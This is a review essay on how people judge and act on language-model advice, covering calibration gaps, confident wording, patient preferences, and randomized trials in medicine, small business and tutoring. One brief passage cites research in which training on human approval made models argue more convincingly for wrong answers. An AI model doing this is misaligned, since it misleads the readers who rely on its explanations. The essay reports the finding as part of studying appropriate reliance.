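A reader would find it easier to judge an answer if its wording showed how likely it was to be right. The model's own probabilities contain some information about this, because answers with higher probabilities tend to be right more often. But chatbots do not normally show these probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the probabilities with readers' confidence and defined two gaps:

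- The calibration gap is the difference between how confident readers are in the model's answers and how confident the model itself is.
- The discrimination gap is the difference between how well readers and the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

A made-up example with four answers shows how the two differ:

| | Answer A (right) | Answer B (right) | Answer C (wrong) | Answer D (wrong) | Average |
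|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 90% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| Reader's confidence | 90% | 80% | 85% | 75% | 82.5% |

Half of the answers are correct, so the model's average confidence is about right, but the reader's is much too high. The calibration gap is 27.5 percentage points.

Discrimination measures how often someone is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, across every pairing of the two. The model is more confident in the right answer in all four pairs, so it scores 100%. The reader is more confident in the right answer in three pairs but trusts C more than B in the fourth, and so scores 75%. Guessing would score 50%. The discrimination gap between the model and the reader is 25 points.

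If general scepticism about chatbots made the reader 27.5 points less confident in every answer, the calibration gap would disappear, but the reader would still trust C more than B.

Steyvers and colleagues tested 301 people. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers recorded each model's confidence in its answer and then prompted it to explain the answer. Participants read the question and the explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most knew too little about the subjects to check the multiple-choice answers.

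People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers and were worse than the models at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This is understandable, since a model prompted to explain an answer will generate supporting reasons even if that answer was barely more likely than the alternatives.

The researchers also varied the length of the explanations and how much confidence they expressed, with three levels of each. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People also responded to statements of confidence or doubt at the start of an explanation. Both gaps narrowed when this wording matched the model's confidence, so that low-confidence answers began with an expression of doubt.

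The choice of questions probably made people look more overconfident than they usually are. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the answers right. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time may be correct about everyday questions but would seem far too trusting on this set. The choice of questions does not explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the discrimination gap is the stronger result.

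Matching the wording to the model's confidence can help only if that confidence is higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. If the model's confidence in a false answer were high, the matched wording would make the error sound more certain.

### When accuracy mattered more than tone

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, reached a more reassuring result. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn, and a child with a high fever. Ten of the chatbot's answers were accurate and five were not. Eight were worded confidently and seven tentatively.

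Accuracy was the strongest predictor of trust. Participants rated their trust in inaccurate answers about 2 points lower on a 7-point scale, while age, previous use of chatbots and confidence in understanding health information made no clear difference. Depending on the answer, 62% to 87% of participants agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, and 11% to 36% agreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate.

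The next table groups the average ratings by the accuracy and wording of the answers. The averages are calculated from Denecke and Gabarron's figures for each answer, and both rating scales run from 1 to 7.

| Kind of answer | Number of answers | Chatbot sounds confident | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident wording | 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Accurate, tentative wording | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
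| Inaccurate, confident wording | 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Inaccurate, tentative wording | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Accuracy affected how confident the chatbot seemed, but wording barely did. Participants may have rated how convincing an answer was when asked how confident it sounded. The tentative answers may also not have been very tentative. One was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", followed by plain instructions to rest and drink water. Denecke and Gabarron did not check beforehand whether people could notice the difference in tone.

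Participants were more willing to follow the inaccurate answers when the wording was tentative than when it was confident. The answers also differed in how obvious their errors were, so this result does not show that hedging makes false advice more persuasive. A confident answer claimed that heartburn is never dangerous and told the user to "just ignore it", and only 11% of participants thought the answer was accurate. A tentative answer attributed a headache to eye strain, which is an everyday explanation, and 36% accepted it.

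Obvious errors probably also explain much of the difference from Shekar and colleagues' results. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, accuracy changed trust by a third of the scale, compared with a twentieth in the GPT-3 experiment. Most adults know that chest pain can be serious, but few could judge GPT-3's reply to someone who asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 wrote that it might, while the doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube.

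Tone may also matter more when readers cannot check the content. This would fit Steyvers and colleagues' finding that wording and length affected people's confidence in answers on unfamiliar subjects. None of the experiments discussed here tested this directly by putting obvious and subtle errors into both confident and tentative wording.

Denecke and Gabarron's design also made errors easier to find. Every participant read three answers about each health problem, two accurate and one inaccurate, and could go back and change their ratings. Someone who had read that chest pain might be a heart attack had good reason to doubt another answer that treated it as minor. A person who gets a single answer from a chatbot can't make that comparison.

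The researchers decided which answers were accurate without having a clinician check them. This matters little for the claim that heartburn is never dangerous, but may matter for less clear cases. For example, they labelled one answer about a child's fever as accurate, and 30% of participants disagreed. Every participant also saw the answers in the same order, so participants may have become more critical as they went along.

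### Where patients and professionals differ

Professionals can check advice that laypeople have to take on trust, so the two groups may prefer different answers. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, Jankowski, Mourad and colleagues (2026) studied 328 patients in hospitals in Switzerland, the United States and Lebanon. Each patient read two answers to a question about medical radiation, one from an official website and one from ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5), without knowing which was which. Patients were more satisfied with ChatGPT's answers (5.7 out of 7, versus 4.8 for the websites), although experts in an earlier study had rated the two sources about equally.

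They also trusted ChatGPT more on every question:

| Question | Trust in ChatGPT | Trust in the website |
|---|---|---|
| What can radiation from an interventional procedure do? | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Have I had too many scans? | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| How long should we wait to conceive after X-rays? | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Must I stop breastfeeding after a CT scan with iodine contrast? | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| How can radiation treat cancer if it is harmful? | 5.2 | 4.4 |

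ChatGPT's lead was largest on conception and breastfeeding, where its answers were also more cautious than the official ones. According to the website, couples need not wait to conceive after diagnostic X-rays. ChatGPT's answer was that it depends, and it included waiting periods of one to three months after significant doses of radiation. On breastfeeding, the website cited American College of Radiology guidelines that the contrast agent is safe for the baby, though a worried mother may pause breastfeeding for 24 hours. ChatGPT's answer was that the usual recommendation is to stop for a short time.

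A mother who trusted ChatGPT might therefore interrupt breastfeeding for no medical reason. Patients saw both answers but had no way to tell which was correct. They may have chosen the one that seemed safer. ChatGPT also recommended talking to a health professional in both cases, which readers may have taken as a sign of responsibility.

Length probably helped ChatGPT too. On the question about past scans, where the website's answer was also long, patients were about equally satisfied with both. On cancer treatment, where the website's answer was only four sentences, average satisfaction was 5.8 for ChatGPT and 4.5 for the website. In their comments, patients called the websites' answers too superficial 57 times and ChatGPT's 10 times. They called ChatGPT's answers too long 16 times.

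For *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg, 2026), 123 Norwegians aged 16 to 20 and 31 health professionals compared answers to young people's questions about mental health. GPT-4 had written one answer to each question, and a professional at ung.no, a government advice service, had written the other. Everyone judged two pairs without knowing the sources:

| | Young people | Professionals |
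|---|---|---|
| Recommended ChatGPT's answers | 52% | 42% |
| Recommended the human answers | 19% | 35% |
| Had mixed or no preferences | 29% | 23% |
| Mentioned any problem with an answer | 49% | 84% |
| Found an answer too detailed, difficult or badly structured | 16% | 61% |

Young people clearly preferred ChatGPT, mainly because they found its advice more relevant and useful. The professionals had no clear preference. There were only 31 professionals, so the difference between the two groups' recommendations could be due to chance. But the professionals were much more likely to find fault. For example, 13% of them objected to how ChatGPT dealt with diagnoses, compared with 2% of the young people.

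The two groups noticed generic advice at similar rates. About 11% of the young people and 13% of the professionals found ChatGPT's answers too general, compared with 2% and 3% for the human answers. Anyone can notice that an answer would suit almost everybody, though a reader may need training to see that a diagnosis is inappropriate.

The professionals worked for ung.no and were probably used to its style and guidelines, so they may have marked down answers that did not follow them. The study also excluded questions about suicide, abuse and eating disorders, where bad advice could do the most damage.

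Laypeople and professionals seem to agree more about tone than about content. Skjuve and colleagues cite research by Kim and others on questions about sleep, in which both groups found ChatGPT more empathetic than sleep specialists. Laypeople also found it more helpful, but professionals found the specialists more helpful. In *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) pooled four studies and found that raters scored models' replies about one standard deviation higher on empathy than physicians' replies, which is a large difference.

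### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Readers who cannot judge an answer from their own knowledge can look for other clues. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues prepared for a larger experiment by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. The participants became suspicious when statements in an explanation contradicted each other, and they looked for sources to check the details.

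In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. They then measured how often people relied on the answer:

| Feature of the response | Reliance on correct answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
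| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but less than with an explanation | Fell |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. Explanations and sources both made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. A source can therefore discourage someone from asking more even if they never open it. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on the links, and other research which found that AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources or made statements that their sources did not support.

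In Kim and colleagues' study, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The chatbots had produced these contradictions on their own, so the explanations may have been worse in other ways too. Such contradictions may become rarer, since training on human approval can make a model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. A reader who has learned to look for contradictions may then take a consistent explanation as evidence that the answer is right.

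A disclaimer helps readers less than a source does because it usually gives them nothing to check. If every answer ends with the same warning that a chatbot is not a doctor, the warning may make readers less confident overall, but it cannot help them tell a right answer from a wrong one. It could therefore narrow the calibration gap but not the discrimination gap.

In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, seven answers had a disclaimer. The share of participants who would seek a second opinion after reading them ranged from 50% for an accurate answer about a rash to 89% for an answer claiming that heartburn is never dangerous. Both answers had a disclaimer, so the difference probably came from the advice itself. The survey cannot show how much disclaimers affect this share, because their wording varied and the published figures for the answers without one contradict each other.

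Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings that fit the symptoms, such as telling someone with chest pain that it could be a heart attack and to call an ambulance. Such warnings can help readers tell which answers call for caution, since they appear only when there is a particular danger. But the chatbot has to detect the danger first, so the warning is likely to be missing from the answers that most need it.

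### What ratings of single answers leave out

A high level of trust is not necessarily a mistake. It depends on how often the adviser is wrong, which a study changes when it deliberately includes many bad answers. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, an average of about 75% of participants accepted each accurate answer and 23% accepted each inaccurate one. Suppose that readers accept answers at these rates whatever the chatbot's error rate:

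| Out of 1,000 answers | One third wrong, as in the survey | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 500 | 713 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 77 | 12 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 13% | 1.6% |

Readers are therefore safer with a better chatbot even if they do not become better judges. But if its remaining errors were so hard to notice that readers accepted wrong answers as often as right ones, 5% of the answers they accepted would be wrong, the same share as among all its answers. Readers would then reject a quarter of the good advice without making the rest any safer.

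Most of these ratings are also participants' predictions of their own behaviour. Shekar and colleagues' participants imagined that they were the patient, and those in Denecke and Gabarron's experiment said what they would do about symptoms they did not have. A parent with a feverish child might follow reassuring advice too readily out of relief, or go to hospital whatever the chatbot says. We can't tell from either experiment which is more common.

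The participants also read finished answers to someone else's questions. A real user decides which symptoms to mention and can object, ask what an answer means, or add a detail that changes it.

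## Trials in which people act on the advice

People can like good advice but ignore it, or misread it and do something else. To measure the effect of advice, researchers can give a model to some people at random, leave the others with their usual resources, and compare the two groups' decisions, exam marks or profits. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike.

### Medical scenarios and the public

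Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for every scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

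The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
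| Model in conversation with a participant: mentioned a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone: chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

With each model, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so. The groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, with no clear difference between them.

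### How the right condition got lost

Some of the loss happened before the model answered. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. Someone who types "I have a terrible headache" may not know that a doctor would want to hear how suddenly it began.

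The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model started with correct suggestions and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, a model focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". Elsewhere in the trial, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

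The largest loss of relevant conditions came at the last step, when users gave their final answers. In at least 47% of the conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition, the user's final answer did not include one. Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often, but its users listed the fewest.

On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the suggestions would have made about 34% of their answers relevant, so participants could hardly tell relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

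### Content and communication

The trial gives different answers about content and communication for its two tasks:

| | Relevant condition | Course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Difference, in percentage points | over 60 | over 12 |

The models could name the conditions, but their exchanges with users failed to convey that information. Their advice on what to do, the decision that matters most to a patient, was itself wrong 43.7% of the time, even when they were given the whole scenario. Perfect communication would therefore have brought participants to only about 56% accuracy. As with ChatGPT Health, the format may account for some of the models' errors, because they had to choose one of a fixed set of options.

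The high score for conditions also slightly overstates the models' accuracy. It measures whether an answer includes at least one relevant condition, so an answer with one good suggestion and several poor ones gets full credit. In the conversations, about two thirds of the suggested conditions were not on the doctors' lists. Some of these may have been sensible guesses from an incomplete description, but the participant still had to choose among the suggestions.

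Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the problem. They tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions and found cases in which a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores on a scenario were unrelated to people's scores on it.

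The participants were not ill, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. A person with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario can convey and has more reason to read the answer carefully, but fear could make that person worse at describing it.

### Medical trials with newer systems

The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and current models have more medical knowledge, but that alone would not supply the symptoms that users leave out. A model could ask for them, and people seem willing to answer. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a Google study, all ten participants answered questions from a prototype that asked them for four turns before giving an answer, and eight preferred it over one that answered first. Their preference does not show that they would have made better decisions with the prototype that asked questions.

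Newer models can still leave the user to work out which part of an answer applies. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical advice for patients, gives an example from ChatGPT-5.5 in May 2026. The answer is relevant but gives conflicting guidance about what to do. A user who then reported weakness on one side of the body should be told to get emergency help at once, while a short note on self-care might be enough for someone who had only skipped a meal and soon recovered. This single example doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

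*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested a more limited kind of help: preparing people for a doctor's appointment. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 adults in the United States through the Google Health app. They compared two versions of an agent designed for this purpose with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, while safety was similarly high for all three systems. Users of the agents were also more likely to feel prepared and know what they wanted to ask.

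The participants answered the survey immediately after the conversation, so the survey could not measure what they later told the doctor or whether their care improved. This limitation is common. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, found that evidence on chatbots for assessing symptoms rested largely on what people intended to do.

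### A business adviser in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya for *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They gave 322 of them, chosen at random, a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions on WhatsApp. They surveyed all 640 about their revenue and profits three times before this and four times afterwards, between May and November 2023.

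The owners asked about everyday problems. A coffee vendor wanted to know how to politely refuse credit to customers who did not pay, and the owner of a small hotel with 10 to 15 customers a day wanted to attract more.

On average, the adviser made no clear difference. Owners with the adviser later reported monthly profits of 25,987 shillings, and those without it 25,699. But among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, access to the adviser lowered performance by nearly 10%. Among those above the median, it may have raised performance by more than 15%. The evidence for harm is stronger, because after a correction for testing several effects, the harm was statistically significant (p = 0.02), while the benefit fell short of the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.09).

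An early version of the paper, from February 2024, suggested that the two groups' results differed because the weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. In the published version, Otis and colleagues find that the groups' questions and the adviser's answers were too similar to explain the difference. They attribute it to which suggestions the owners chose to carry out.

According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, weaker owners tended to act on generic advice, such as offering discounts or advertising more, while stronger owners made changes tailored to their own businesses. To illustrate how this could work, Otis and colleagues contrast general price cuts with a suggestion to rent out new gaming accessories.

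A discount can reduce a shop's profit even if it increases sales. Suppose a shop buys an item for 40 shillings and sells it for 50, making a profit of 10. A 10% discount lowers the price to 45 and the profit to 5, so the shop must sell twice as many items to make the same total profit. Whether it can depends on its customers and competitors, and the adviser knows only what the owner typed about them. "Cut your prices" and "keep your body straight" are equally generic, but a shop that cuts its prices can lose money for weeks before the owner notices.

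The trial is therefore indirect evidence that generic advice can do harm, because Otis and colleagues randomised access to the adviser, not the suggestions that owners followed. Weaker owners might also have lost money on tailored suggestions if they lacked the cash or skill to carry them out well.

### Mathematics practice with and without safeguards

Students use advice differently, because their goal is to manage without it later. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two chatbots at a high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another with a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints and did not reveal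 the answer, and a third without a chatbot.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to this third group:

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Later test without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more | No difference |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. Even a correct solution to a practice problem can teach little, because the student no longer has to work it out. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who used AI, including high achievers, were also too optimistic about what they had learned.

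The comparison between the two chatbots does not isolate the effect of withholding answers, because the tutor version also had the teachers' solutions and so made fewer mistakes.

### Gains in learning

Several later trials have found that students learn more with a model. They report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.32 SD would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

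| Trial | Comparison | Gain on a test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* | Classes with and without AI designed by the instructor | 0.32 SD |
| *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) | An AI tutor and ordinary revision for school science exams | 0.33 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* | 35 minutes of study with and without AI | 0.28 SD, and 0.21 SD a week later |

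The university trial is the largest, with 7,200 students. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to start using them immediately or wait a term. Most instructors set up their tools to make students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Exam scores rose, but measures of engagement and satisfaction did not, so course evaluations would not have shown the benefit.

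Li and colleagues credit the gains to the instructors' knowledge of their students. This is plausible, but the trial could not test it because no classes received a standard chatbot for comparison. The tools ranged from tutors to role-play exercises, and the researchers could not tell which of them worked. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59 SD.

In the school science trial, uneven dropout is a more serious problem. Of the 929 students who took the first test, 285 did not take the second, and a larger share dropped out of the control group (33.2%) than out of the tutoring group (27.7%). If the control group lost more of its strong students, the tutor would look better than it was.

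Contractor and Reyes studied an ordinary chatbot without safeguards. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, and most of those used ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, although the later difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating, because this group broke the test rules more often. When the researchers excluded everyone who admitted to this, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD.

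The result depended on what students used the chatbot for. Contractor and Reyes read the conversations and compared students who asked for explanations with the few who had ChatGPT write for them:

| Compared with students without AI | Asked for explanations | Had AI write |
|---|---|---|
| Essay written with AI available | +0.09 SD | +1.50 SD |
| Essay a week later without AI | +0.23 SD | −0.14 SD |
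| Test a week later | +0.24 SD | −0.24 SD |

Students chose how to use the chatbot, so those who delegated the writing may have been less interested in the topic from the start. Only about 9% of those who used AI delegated the writing, and both of their results a week later are imprecise. But other experiments provide similar evidence. Contractor and Reyes cite six in which researchers steered learners towards using AI as a tutor, and this raised later test scores in four of them. In one of the four, the Turkish trial, the tutor version led to test scores 0.18 SD higher than the ordinary chatbot did.

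Students do not necessarily learn more from a more capable model. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. The paper suggests that the tasks rarely required abilities that the older model lacked.

### Whether tutors that experts prefer teach more

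*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured both the quality of the teaching and its results. The 2,383 participants were preparing for questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Each took a test before and after spending an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. The AI tutors included both frontier models and small, cheap ones from 2026.

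People who had an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and two more correct answers out of 27. They improved by 0.58 points less than people who had a human tutor, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent in mathematics and overall, but the study could not establish this for verbal questions. Nobody in the trial practised alone, so some of the 6.15 points may come from the hour of practice and not from the tutors' explanations.

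In a second study, 51 expert tutors compared, two at a time, lesson plans and practice problems from the models. They clearly preferred some models, particularly Anthropic's Opus models. Northcutt and colleagues also checked each conversation for six good teaching behaviours, such as asking the student to explain something. A behaviour counted if it appeared at least once, so this score is a form of indicator coverage.

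Some models that did badly in these rankings still produced gains as large as those from human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that faster replies helped. In mathematics, students sent more messages to tutors that replied faster, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems learned more. These are correlations, and they did not appear for verbal questions. Another possible explanation is that a good lesson plan matters more over a term than in a single hour.

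### Which trials checked the advice

Most trials measured the results of advice more carefully than its quality. The table shows what the researchers examined in each case.

| Trial | What they checked about the advice | What they measured in the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Agreement with doctors' answers | Conditions named and action chosen |
| *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* | Clinicians' ratings of safety, fit and completeness | How prepared people felt |
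| Otis and colleagues | Topics and wording of questions and answers | Revenue and profits |
| Bastani and colleagues | Errors in the chatbot's solutions | Practice and test scores |
| Li and colleagues | Students' and instructors' opinions of the tools | Exam scores |
| Contractor and Reyes | What students asked the chatbot to do | Test and essay scores |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Experts' comparisons of teaching materials | Test scores |

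If a trial measures only results, a failure is hard to interpret. The Kenyan owners who lost money may have received bad advice, chosen badly from a mix of good and bad advice, or carried out good advice poorly. Bean and colleagues compared the models' suggestions with doctors' answers and found that many people had received a correct suggestion but not used it.

### Whether the recipient's knowledge explains the results

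One explanation for the mixed results is that fluent advice helps people who know enough to judge it. The Kenyan trial fits this, since the owners who were already doing well seem to have picked better suggestions. Contractor and Reyes also cite a drafting assistant that improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases, and half of the students had a model's help. Those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model correctly diagnosed a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, and none of the others did. The students with a model apparently knew enough to accept a diagnosis they would not have thought of themselves. Members of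 the public, by contrast, named fewer relevant conditions with a model than without one, though the models and cases were different.

But experts can also misjudge advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions made 736 pairs of decisions. The model gave sources for its answers, and the researchers did not warn the physicians that some answers were wrong. Its advice made the physicians more accurate overall but led some to rely on wrong answers. In an earlier study that Bean and colleagues cite, physicians with a model did only slightly better than those without one. Both groups did worse than the model alone, so the physicians who had it must have disregarded some good advice.

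The stronger Kenyan businesses also differed from the weaker ones in more than their owners' knowledge. They may have had more money or a better location, and a shop with savings can afford to try a new product. Experience with chatbots does not seem to explain why the two groups' results differed, since the adviser's effect did not clearly depend on whether owners had often used ChatGPT before.

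The tutoring trials are the hardest to explain by what participants already knew, because learners gained from advice on subjects they had not mastered. But they needed less judgement than the people given medical scenarios. The GRE tutors received each student's mistakes from the first test, so the student did not have to decide what to report. Practice problems then let the student quickly check whether an explanation had helped. The people with medical scenarios had to choose which symptoms to mention and which suggestion to believe, and they got no feedback if they chose wrongly.

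Knowledge probably matters most when recipients have to select the facts and suggestions themselves. For students, effort may matter as much. Contractor and Reyes describe a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI use lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as their classmates scored about the same as those who did not use it.

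A further trial in Kenya could test how much it matters which suggestions owners choose to follow. Business experts could remove the generic or harmful suggestions before some of the owners saw them. If the weaker owners then stopped losing money, their main difficulty was probably choosing among the suggestions. If they lost as much as before, the cause would more likely be how they carried out the advice.
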